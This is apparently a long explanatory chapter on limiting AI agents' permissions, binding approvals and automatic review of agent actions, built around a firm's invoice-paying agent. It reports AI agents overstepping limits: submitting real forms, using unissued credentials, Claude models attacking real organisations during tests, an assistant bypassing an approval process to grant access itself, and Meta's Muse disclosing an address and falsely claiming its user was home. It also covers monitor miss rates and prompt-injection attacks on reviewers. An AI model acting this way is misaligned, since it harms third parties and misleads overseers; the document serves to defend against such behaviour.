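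The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it for investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model treated a real form as though submitting it would have no real consequences. OpenAI tells its models to assume that side effects are real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if they seem to be in a test.

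In another evaluation, an unreleased research model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, the practice copy sometimes failed to open, or the model closed it by accident. Several times, the model then went to the real government website and submitted the real form. The tool and the task were the same in both places and only the destination differed, so a check of the web address could have identified the real submission, but a label on the browser tool could not. Anthropic has not named the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the form also bound anyone or disclosed anything.

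In a third case, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. The effect of a click can be hard to predict because some websites ask for confirmation and others don't, and the button may look the same on both. A harness can't reliably tell them apart either, so it should treat every form submission as final unless somebody has tested that site.

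The report also includes cases in which models only read data. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to request data directly from the server. The model changed no records and spent no money, so a rule that only checks writing would have allowed these requests. They fall under the heading for new access because the model used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

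These cases show that a list of forbidden acts can miss an ordinary web form. They don't show how often agents do such things, because Anthropic doesn't give the total number of tasks. For the invoice agent, the firm could have the harness stop every form submission except on the specific forms the firm has already tested on customer websites.

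## Granting an agent only the permissions a task needs

The firm's permission rules have so far been the same for every session. The invoice agent can make payments even when the owner only asks it to count last month's invoices, which requires no bank access. Under least privilege, the harness would grant payment rights only for tasks that involve paying. A person or program then has to work out what access each task needs, and the harness has to enforce those limits.

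### A scope record for one morning's invoices

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec proposes keeping a record of each scope in a partly structured form, so that software can check, enforce and audit it. OpenAI gives an example with five fields. For the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry for this morning |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | Search the mailbox, read invoices, add entries to the accounts, make payments |
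| `latest_time` | 12:00 today |
| `max_cost` | €5,000 in total |
| `tool_constraints` | Pay only suppliers already in the accounts, at the account number recorded there, and at most €2,000 per payment |
| `additional_details` | "Leave anything we're disputing for me." |

The harness can enforce the first four fields by comparing them with the tool, time, amount and recipient of each call. The last field is free text that the model must interpret, so it is an instruction rather than a permission. If paying a disputed invoice would be costly, the firm should mark disputed invoices in the accounts and add a constraint that blocks paying them.

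The agent can draft the record itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, then waits for the user to agree before booking anything. If the invoice agent reads the morning's emails before drafting the record, a stranger's text can influence the permissions it asks for. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that avoids this problem by setting a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model sees any files or tool results.

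### The intersection rule

The scope record is only one of the limits on the agent. The owner's own rights, the skill in use and the firm's policy also apply, and the agent should be able to do only what all of them allow:

P_effective = P_user ∩ P_task ∩ P_skill ∩ P_policy

Each P is a set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in both sets. The table shows the rule applied while the agent uses its filing skill.

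| Action | Owner's rights | Task | Filing skill | Firm's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an entry to the accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay a known supplier €1,840 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Denied |
| Email a customer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Denied |
| Delete last year's accounts | Yes | No | No | No | Denied |

If an agent's permissions are intersected with those in a new skill's manifest, the skill can narrow the agent's permissions but can't add to them. SkillGuard instead adds a skill's permissions to those of the session.

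The rule needs care when a task uses several skills. If the filing skill allows entries but not payments, and the payment skill allows the reverse, intersecting all four sets with the extra skill's permissions would let the agent do neither. The harness should instead apply only the skill in use for the current step. It may be unable to determine which one that is, because the text of both skills stays in the context. Running each skill in a separate session would solve this, but would require passing information between the sessions.

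A rule that checks each action separately can't catch dangerous combinations of permissions, such as access to both payroll and outside email. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to a permission ceiling for the agent's role and a classifier that evaluates the task. *Governed Individuation* (2026) warns of a similar problem when an agent builds a new skill from old ones. If the new skill inherits their permissions and nobody checks what it can do as a whole, it may widen what the agent can do without anyone noticing.

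### Working out what a task needs

Many services already divide access into permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user connect an app to an account without giving the app the password. The user grants the app one or more OAuth scopes, such as permission to read email. An OAuth scope is narrower than the scope of a task. The firm could choose the OAuth scopes by hand for each task, but a service may offer dozens with confusing names.

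Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the choice. Their system sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials, which the agent never sees. It works as follows:

1. It groups each service's operations by the OAuth scopes that allow them. A group that allows more operations counts as more sensitive.
2. The agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to use.
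3. A solver finds the least sensitive set of groups that covers the plan.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those permissions, the system asks for them.
5. It checks every later call against what the user has granted and rejects the rest.

Step 3 is an integer linear programme, which minimises a weighted sum by making yes-or-no choices. In simplified form, the solver sets x_g to 1 if it grants group g and 0 if it doesn't, and minimises Σ_g c_g x_g, where the weight c_g is higher for more sensitive groups. Each operation in the plan needs at least one granted group that allows it. For a plan that only reads email, a read-only group and a full-access group would both meet this constraint, but the solver would choose the read-only group because its weight is lower.

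Zhu and colleagues tested this on invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and compared the solver with language models given the same information. The commercial models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the smallest sufficient set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so only 20–34% of the time. For requests that involved several services, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than necessary on average, while Qwen3-30B's allowed more than twice as many. The solver and the checks added 1–6% to the running time.

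Developers also request more permissions than their software needs. Zhu and colleagues found six cases of this among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions that covered 50 operations when 32 were enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although ChatGPT presented the connector as read-only.

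The solver minimises permissions for the plan it receives, but that plan comes from a model that may have misunderstood the request or followed an injection. If the plan includes deleting emails, the smallest sufficient set includes permission to delete them, and only the user's answer at step 4 can prevent the deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that a task may also have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique. When there are several, the solver chooses between them based on how many operations each permission group allows, not how much harm each operation could do.

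OAuth scopes are also too coarse for payments. A scope typically permits a kind of operation, such as transfers, without limiting the amount or the recipient. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes that asking an agent to transfer $100 to Bob should authorise only that transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that this approach let through every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call in its tests. Those results are weaker evidence about ordinary requests, which are often vague. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that software may misread an ambiguous task, and that a manipulated prompt could lead it to authorise more than the user intended.

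### How often models choose too much or too little

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a good model will choose modest permissions by itself, using AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 command-line tasks. For each task, the model must list the files that an agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and software checked whether the agent could finish the task and whether an attack would succeed.

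Leading models often left out files the task needed and, in the same answer, granted access to files it didn't, so a firm can't correct this by telling the model to be stricter or more generous. Longer reasoning didn't help either and only made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Splitting the job into two steps did help. The model first imagined carrying out the task and listed everything it would need, then questioned each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it lowered the success of attacks for every model.

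*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for ten models. Each model had to choose one of 20 skills for a request and, in a separate test, choose tools for a skill it already had. The skills and tools ranged from read-only access to administrative control, but the descriptions shown to the models didn't state these levels. The table covers four of the models. The "too little" columns are what remains after the other two and include cases where the model chose nothing.

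| Model | Right skill | Skill too broad | Too little | Right tools | Tools beyond those needed | Too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% | 51.2% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 47.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 47.2% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 22.7% | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 51.3% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 25.9% | 45.0% | 29.1% |

The results for tools probably overstate the danger. Li and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference answer, even one that is no more powerful. Both tests also gave the models overlapping options designed to make the broader ones attractive, and the skill test didn't tell them to prefer the narrowest. The figures show that models don't choose narrow permissions by default, but not how often a deployed agent would misuse broader ones.

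*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents turned to a powerful tool more often after a weaker one had temporarily failed, and that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection against this. If the tool that reads invoices times out, the agent should retry it rather than switch to one with full access to the mailbox.

### Skills that do more than the user asked

A useful skill can still do more than a task needs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that records periods of concentrated work and graphs them. A user who asks for last week's graph needs only local records, but the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, along with details of the computer and the commands typed on it. A user who had asked for a report to be sent might have wanted part of this, so whether the skill does too much depends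 on what the user asked for.

Wu and colleagues therefore judge each action a together with the user's request p:

OverPriv(a, p) = type(a) ∈ T ∧ (¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p))

T is the set of sensitive kinds of action, such as reading private data or running commands. Auth means the request covers the action, and Unnec means the agent could complete the request without it. A sensitive action is over-privileged if the user didn't authorise it or the agent didn't need it for the task.

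*SkillScope* maps a skill's written steps and code into a single graph and picks out suspicious actions. It then generates requests that would lead to those actions and runs the skill with and without each action. Of 200 skills labelled by people, 100 were over-privileged. *SkillScope* found 95 of these and wrongly flagged six of the others. It also flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%, and manual checks of a sample suggested that about 94% of these flags were correct. Most of the problems were in the written instructions, so a scanner that reads only code would miss them.

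The system can also rewrite a skill so that it takes a questionable action only when the request requires it. In the test, this cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still worked. But the new condition is only an instruction to the model, so the harness must enforce it too.

A simpler test is to remove a permission and see whether the task still works. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read, removing one permission at a time and repeating the task in a restricted sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. The method can mislead if two permissions can replace each other, because the task will still work when either one is removed but fail when both are.

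### Teaching a model to limit its sub-agents

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) uses skills to train a model to grant better permissions. A record of a successful task shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. A skill's procedure is more informative because it describes what each step requires.

The researchers had a language model turn skills into tasks with step-by-step procedures. A teacher agent then carried out the tasks and gave each sub-agent a set of files F and tools T for its step. A second model rejected runs that failed, opened protected files or didn't really use the skill, which left 2,871 of 4,413 runs. The researchers removed the procedures from these runs before training, so the student model had to infer the permissions from the task. The table shows the student's results on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents, before and after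 training.

| Model | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 59.9% → 73.3% | 35.4% → 59.5% | 45.0% → 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1% → 57.3% | 21.7% → 43.9% | 38.8% → 45.0% |

Precision falls when a model grants unnecessary permissions but not when it leaves out necessary ones, so a model could improve its precision just by granting less. The rise in completed tasks suggests that these models did more than that. Both models are fairly small, and even the larger one granted access to many files that its sub-agents didn't need. The training also depends on the procedures specifying the right permissions. If many skills specify too many, as *SkillScope* found, a model trained on them may learn to do the same.

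### Enforcement outside the model

However the permissions are chosen, the harness has to check every call against them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common toolkits for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent can see, but by default don't check whether each call is authorised. With those defaults, an agent that has a payment tool could make any payment the tool supports.

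Progent fills this gap with rules about a tool's name and arguments. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), Progent checks every call with a fixed procedure, so the same call always gets the same answer, and no wording in an email can change the rule. The check has to look at the call itself. In *Conflux* (2026), the component that approves actions reads the actual action and its arguments and ignores the model's description of them. Otherwise, a payment to a thief could be approved because the model described it as "settling the usual paper bill."

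Fixed rules work well for amounts and account numbers, but less well for a limit such as "only discuss this order with the supplier." *MasDrift* (2026) uses a language model to compare the agent's call with such a limit and label it a match, a mismatch or uncertain. If the comparison fails for technical reasons, the call counts as uncertain rather than permitted.

A rule about a single call can't be used to detect whether a stranger's text led the agent to make it. CaMeL separates control from untrusted data by using two language models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request, and the other extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to read the invoice, find the supplier in the accounts and pay the amount due. Text hidden in the invoice could give a false amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails the payroll to a stranger.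 This protection is harder to keep when the steps depend on what the agent reads, as in a request to "do whatever the supplier needs."

Information-flow labels deal with the false amount. They extend the provenance labels on the agent's memories by recording how secret each piece of data is as well as how far it is trusted. If the agent combines x and y to produce z, then:

trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

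secrecy(z) = max(secrecy(x), secrecy(y))

A total based on one trusted and one untrusted figure is untrusted, and a summary that draws on the payroll is as secret as the payroll. FIDES works this way. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar design, in which labels on the fields of each tool result carry over to later calls. Its rules specify which fields are untrusted and which arguments are sensitive. They do not depend on recognising malicious wording, so rephrasing an attack does not help the attacker.

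Credentials also need limits. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based limits may reach data that nobody meant it to have. Short-lived credentials also help, because an attacker can't use one that has expired. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over a permission's whole life. For example, an agent could pass every check and still hold payment rights after it has finished making payments. A permission can also end before the agent acts, without the harness noticing. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues that an approval must still be valid when an action takes lasting effect, not just when the agent planned it.

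A sandbox covers programs that don't go through the harness's tools. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes sandboxes with separate limits on network access, files and system privileges, each of which a firm can leave open, restrict or lock. The operating system enforces these limits on every process. The network limit is especially useful for an agent that reads private data, because it can restrict the agent to a short list of addresses and so prevent it from sending the data to an attacker's server.

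### One payment through the checks

Suppose a regular supplier has sent an invoice for €1,840, and the agent has already paid €1,100 of this morning's €5,000. The payment would pass through these steps:

1. The owner approves the scope record before the agent opens any email.
2. The agent reads the invoice. The harness labels the amount and the account number as untrusted because they came from an email.
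3. The model switches to the payment skill and proposes a payment with the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number.
4. The harness checks the call against all four sets of permissions. The tool is on the list, it is not yet noon, the payment is under €2,000 and the new total would be €2,940.
5. Because the amount is untrusted, the harness looks for an unpaid order in the accounts with the same supplier and amount. It finds one that an employee entered last week.
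6. The harness takes the account number from the supplier's record and reserves €1,840 of the budget, so that another payment made at the same time can't use it.
7. It checks that the owner hasn't stopped the task and that the order is still unpaid. It then obtains a credential that works for this payment only and expires within a minute, and the bank tool sends the money.

An invoice for €18,400 fails at step 4, and a second copy of the same invoice fails at step 5 because the order is no longer open. A dishonest supplier who bills the right amount for paper that never arrives would still get paid. To prevent that, the accounts would need a record of deliveries as well as orders.

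Step 5 can also block a legitimate payment if the supplier adds €12 for postage and the amounts no longer match. The firm could allow a difference of up to €20, but a thief who knew this could add €19 to every invoice.

### Security gains and lost work

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge authorization systems by their false denials, delays and demands on users as well as by the attacks they stop. Published results rarely cover all of these. *MiniScope* reports the delay and estimates the number of prompts. In its simulation of Gmail, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. The paper doesn't test real users, and its guarantee doesn't cover attacks that stay within a permission the user has granted.

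*Permission Denied* tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits and found that the effects on success and cost differed between models. Results for SkillGuard were also uneven, so a firm that tightens its sandbox should repeat its own tests with the model it uses.

*AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent that starts with few permissions and requests more when a task seems to need them. In the paper's tests, all of the agents ran behind the same enforcement layer, which blocked forbidden actions. The researchers therefore accept that these results don't show that their own agent is safer.

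Even perfect enforcement would leave some harm. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studied groups of agents whose software permissions went beyond their assigned work. Agents overstepped only when the forbidden option was listed for them, and competition between agents made overstepping more likely. Enforcement outside the model stopped the harm from overstepping, but agents could still misreport their own state while staying within scope. The invoice agent might similarly report that it had checked an invoice when it hadn't, and payment rules would not detect this.

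### When the stated limits are not the real ones

A restriction can also go unenforced without anyone realising. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

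Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems after it was unable to abort its task.

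The prompts told the models "You have no internet access," which described their environment without setting a permission or giving an instruction. The description was false, so nothing kept the models off the internet, and it gave them a reason to think that whatever they found there was part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models could attack. In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

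Anthropic has since revised that diagnosis and now also identifies two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The evidence comes partly from rerunning the models from points in the original records with some details changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised an attack. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7 but might not have been enough for Mythos 5.

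Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real system was involved. This is a practical reason to base checks on the action and its destination and to disregard the model's account of them.

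Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes it made over the following month. By default, tests of hacking ability must now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and someone must verify this before each test. A classifier blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Test designers must also confirm that each task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for others. Prompts must list what is in and out of scope and state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been closed as intended, but it is also changing how it trains its models.

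A firm can check its own limits in the same way, using test accounts instead of real ones. Before the invoice agent starts work, and again after any change to the harness, the firm should test it with a payment over €2,000, a payment to an unknown supplier and a request to an address outside the permitted list. If any of these goes through, the scope record lists a limit that isn't enforced.

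## Approval before an action and undoing it afterwards

The scope record lets the invoice agent pay known suppliers up to €2,000 at a time. The firm has larger bills too, so it replaces the block on larger payments with an ask rule, and the owner decides on each one. This protects the firm only if the payment sent is the one the owner reviewed. Some mistakes will still get through, so the firm also needs ways to reverse them or keep them small.

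### What an approval contains

It is easy to treat a yes to a goal as a yes to any reasonable way of reaching it. An owner who approves "settle up with the paper supplier" has left the amount and the account number to the agent. UT Austin teaches students to build approvals that cover one exact action and lapse if anything about it changes. For an invoice of €2,640, the harness might prepare this record:

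| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | One bank transfer |
| Recipient | The supplier's name, with the account number from the firm's accounts |
| Amount | €2,640.00 |
| Purpose | Invoice 3107, for an order placed on 2 October |
| Conditions | The order is still unpaid |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after the owner approves |
| One-time number | A random number that the harness accepts once |

The payment then goes through these steps:

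1. The harness calculates a hash of the record and shows the owner the same details.
2. The owner approves. The harness stores the hash with the owner's name and the time.
3. Just before the payment runs, the harness builds the record again from the actual call and calculates a second hash.
4. It compares the two hashes and checks the expiry, the one-time number and the conditions.
5. If everything matches, the bank tool sends the money. The harness saves the bank's reference as a receipt.

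Step 4 requires the hash of the payment about to run to match the hash of the payment the owner saw. A corrected invoice for €2,652 produces a different hash, so the owner has to approve again. The same happens if an employee changes the supplier's account number before the payment runs.

The owner's screen must show the recipient and amount from the record, not just the model's summary, because the hashes would match even if the summary were misleading.

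The one-time number also helps if the connection fails after the bank has received the payment. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a request system that recognises an identical retry and returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. If a payment tool did the same, a retry would not pay the supplier twice.

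### Why the agent can't approve its own actions

Vuppala's team tested an assistant that filed requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. No attacker was involved, and the assistant was trying to help. If it had also been able to approve requests, the records would have shown a properly approved change.

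The invoice agent could get into the same position if it controls a browser where the owner is logged in. The owner should therefore approve large payments with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey, a login credential that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint on a phone. The agent should also have no access to the files where the harness stores approvals, and another agent's message that "the owner said yes" shouldn't count as approval.

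If the owner doesn't answer a request to approve a payment, the payment should wait. UT Austin warns developers never to treat a person's unavailability as permission. The harness can save the prepared payment and the reason it stopped, so the owner can decide quickly later.

### How often people approve without reading

These precautions depend on the owner reading the record. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for their approval, which suggests that they read some kinds of request more closely than others.

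Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model decides, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

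Auto mode caught almost everything the testers caught. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode still missed 11%.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own data. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its product. These limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since the same kind of tester did worse after more prompts. An owner who sees two payment requests a week is in a much better position than one who sees fifty requests a morning.

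### The Muse keyboard sale

Letting the user permanently approve a whole class of actions reduces the number of approval prompts. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig."

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of what followed. A buyer named Usman agreed on a price for a keyboard with Muse and received Robb's address. He arrived that evening with his wife and daughter and messaged that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't home and didn't know about the sale. Usman left after about 20 minutes. An hour later, Muse apologised in Robb's name and claimed he had been "tied up."

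Reports of the price differ. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives a listing price of CA$15, based on Robb's screenshots, while Mint reports an accepted offer of $600 and mentions an error in how the price was displayed.

Robb first said he had never allowed Muse to share his address. He then went through the records with Meta and found that he had misunderstood a setting, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Muse had asked whether it could send automatic messages to buyers, once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always." The messages followed a template that included the pickup address he had entered. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting a particular offer.

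Mint reports that Meta found no breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer. There may well have been no breach, since Robb had allowed the messages. But that one permission let Muse answer a question, accept a price, disclose an address and claim that Robb was at home. These actions have very different consequences, and even with a clearer prompt, the user would still have to foresee all of them.

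When Meta launched Muse, it said that users could limit permissions to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta executives also worried that people would approve requests reflexively if Muse asked about every small action. As a middle course, Muse could tell a buyer that an item is available without asking the user, but need approval for any message that accepts an offer or contains an address. The approval request would show the buyer's name, the price, the address and the time.

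Robb later told Muse to stop sharing his address and asked some friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to the Cypriot outlet Politis. His request was presumably only an instruction to the model and did not revoke its standing permission to send messages.

### A second model as the reviewer

Automatic review checks actions without asking a person each time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

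The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same evidence and makes the final decision. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

Anthropic measured the classifier's false positives, which are harmless actions it blocks, and its false negatives, which are dangerous actions it lets through.

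| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send private data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an overeager agent, but it is based on only about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

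The effect of these rates over 1,000 actions depends on how many of the actions are dangerous. The table below uses the rates of 0.4% and 17%.

| Dangerous actions per 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 3.8 |

If dangerous actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms, though the agent usually only has to retry. With ten dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84% if misses are independent. That risk may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not when it is a large payment to a thief.

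In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. A bound approval avoids this because it names the action. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

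Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of these were file edits that never reached the classifier. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, but it does show that a reviewer's error rate excludes actions that never reach the reviewer.

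OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

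In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's miss rate was 17%, but on real cases, so the two rates can't be used to rank the products. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. The remaining 0.9% are false positives only if users were right to approve those requests.

The two reviewers also receive different information. Auto-review reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to any hostile text they contain. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving some actions.

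Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Much of the difference came from the models themselves. Without any reviewer, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented more than two thirds of the otherwise successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

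A user can overrule Auto-review, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the override covers only one retry of the exact action that was denied, and the reviewer checks that retry too. Both products also stop an agent after three denials in a row.

Some firms use automatic review for most work and have people review the rest. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when he works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for its blog, so their examples don't show that the arrangement is safe. It would still suit the invoice agent. A second model could review routine tool calls, while the owner approved large payments and any email that committed the firm to something.

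### Trying an action on a copy first

A reviewer that reads only a command may not be able to tell what it will do. For instance, `make clean` runs whatever steps the project's Makefile lists under `clean`, which may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. The reviewer can find out through a dry run, which carries out the action where it can do no lasting harm.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's shell commands before deciding whether to keep their changes. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command there without network access. A second model receives a short report of which files changed, what secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

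The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a matching version in which the tool was harmless.

| Who decides, and on what basis | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
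| The same model, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Auto mode's result does not fairly measure the product, because Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. The comparison among the last three rows is stronger because only the evidence changed.

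A dry run can mislead if the command behaves differently the second time. Caper avoids this by keeping the dry run's result instead of running the command again. A hostile program could still detect the sandbox and wait until later to do harm, and the tests didn't include such programs.

A dry run on a copy of the firm's accounts could show the owner whether removing duplicate invoices would delete 4 entries or 400. The firm can't use a dry run to test how the bank or a customer would respond to an action, because it can't copy them.

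### Which actions somebody can undo

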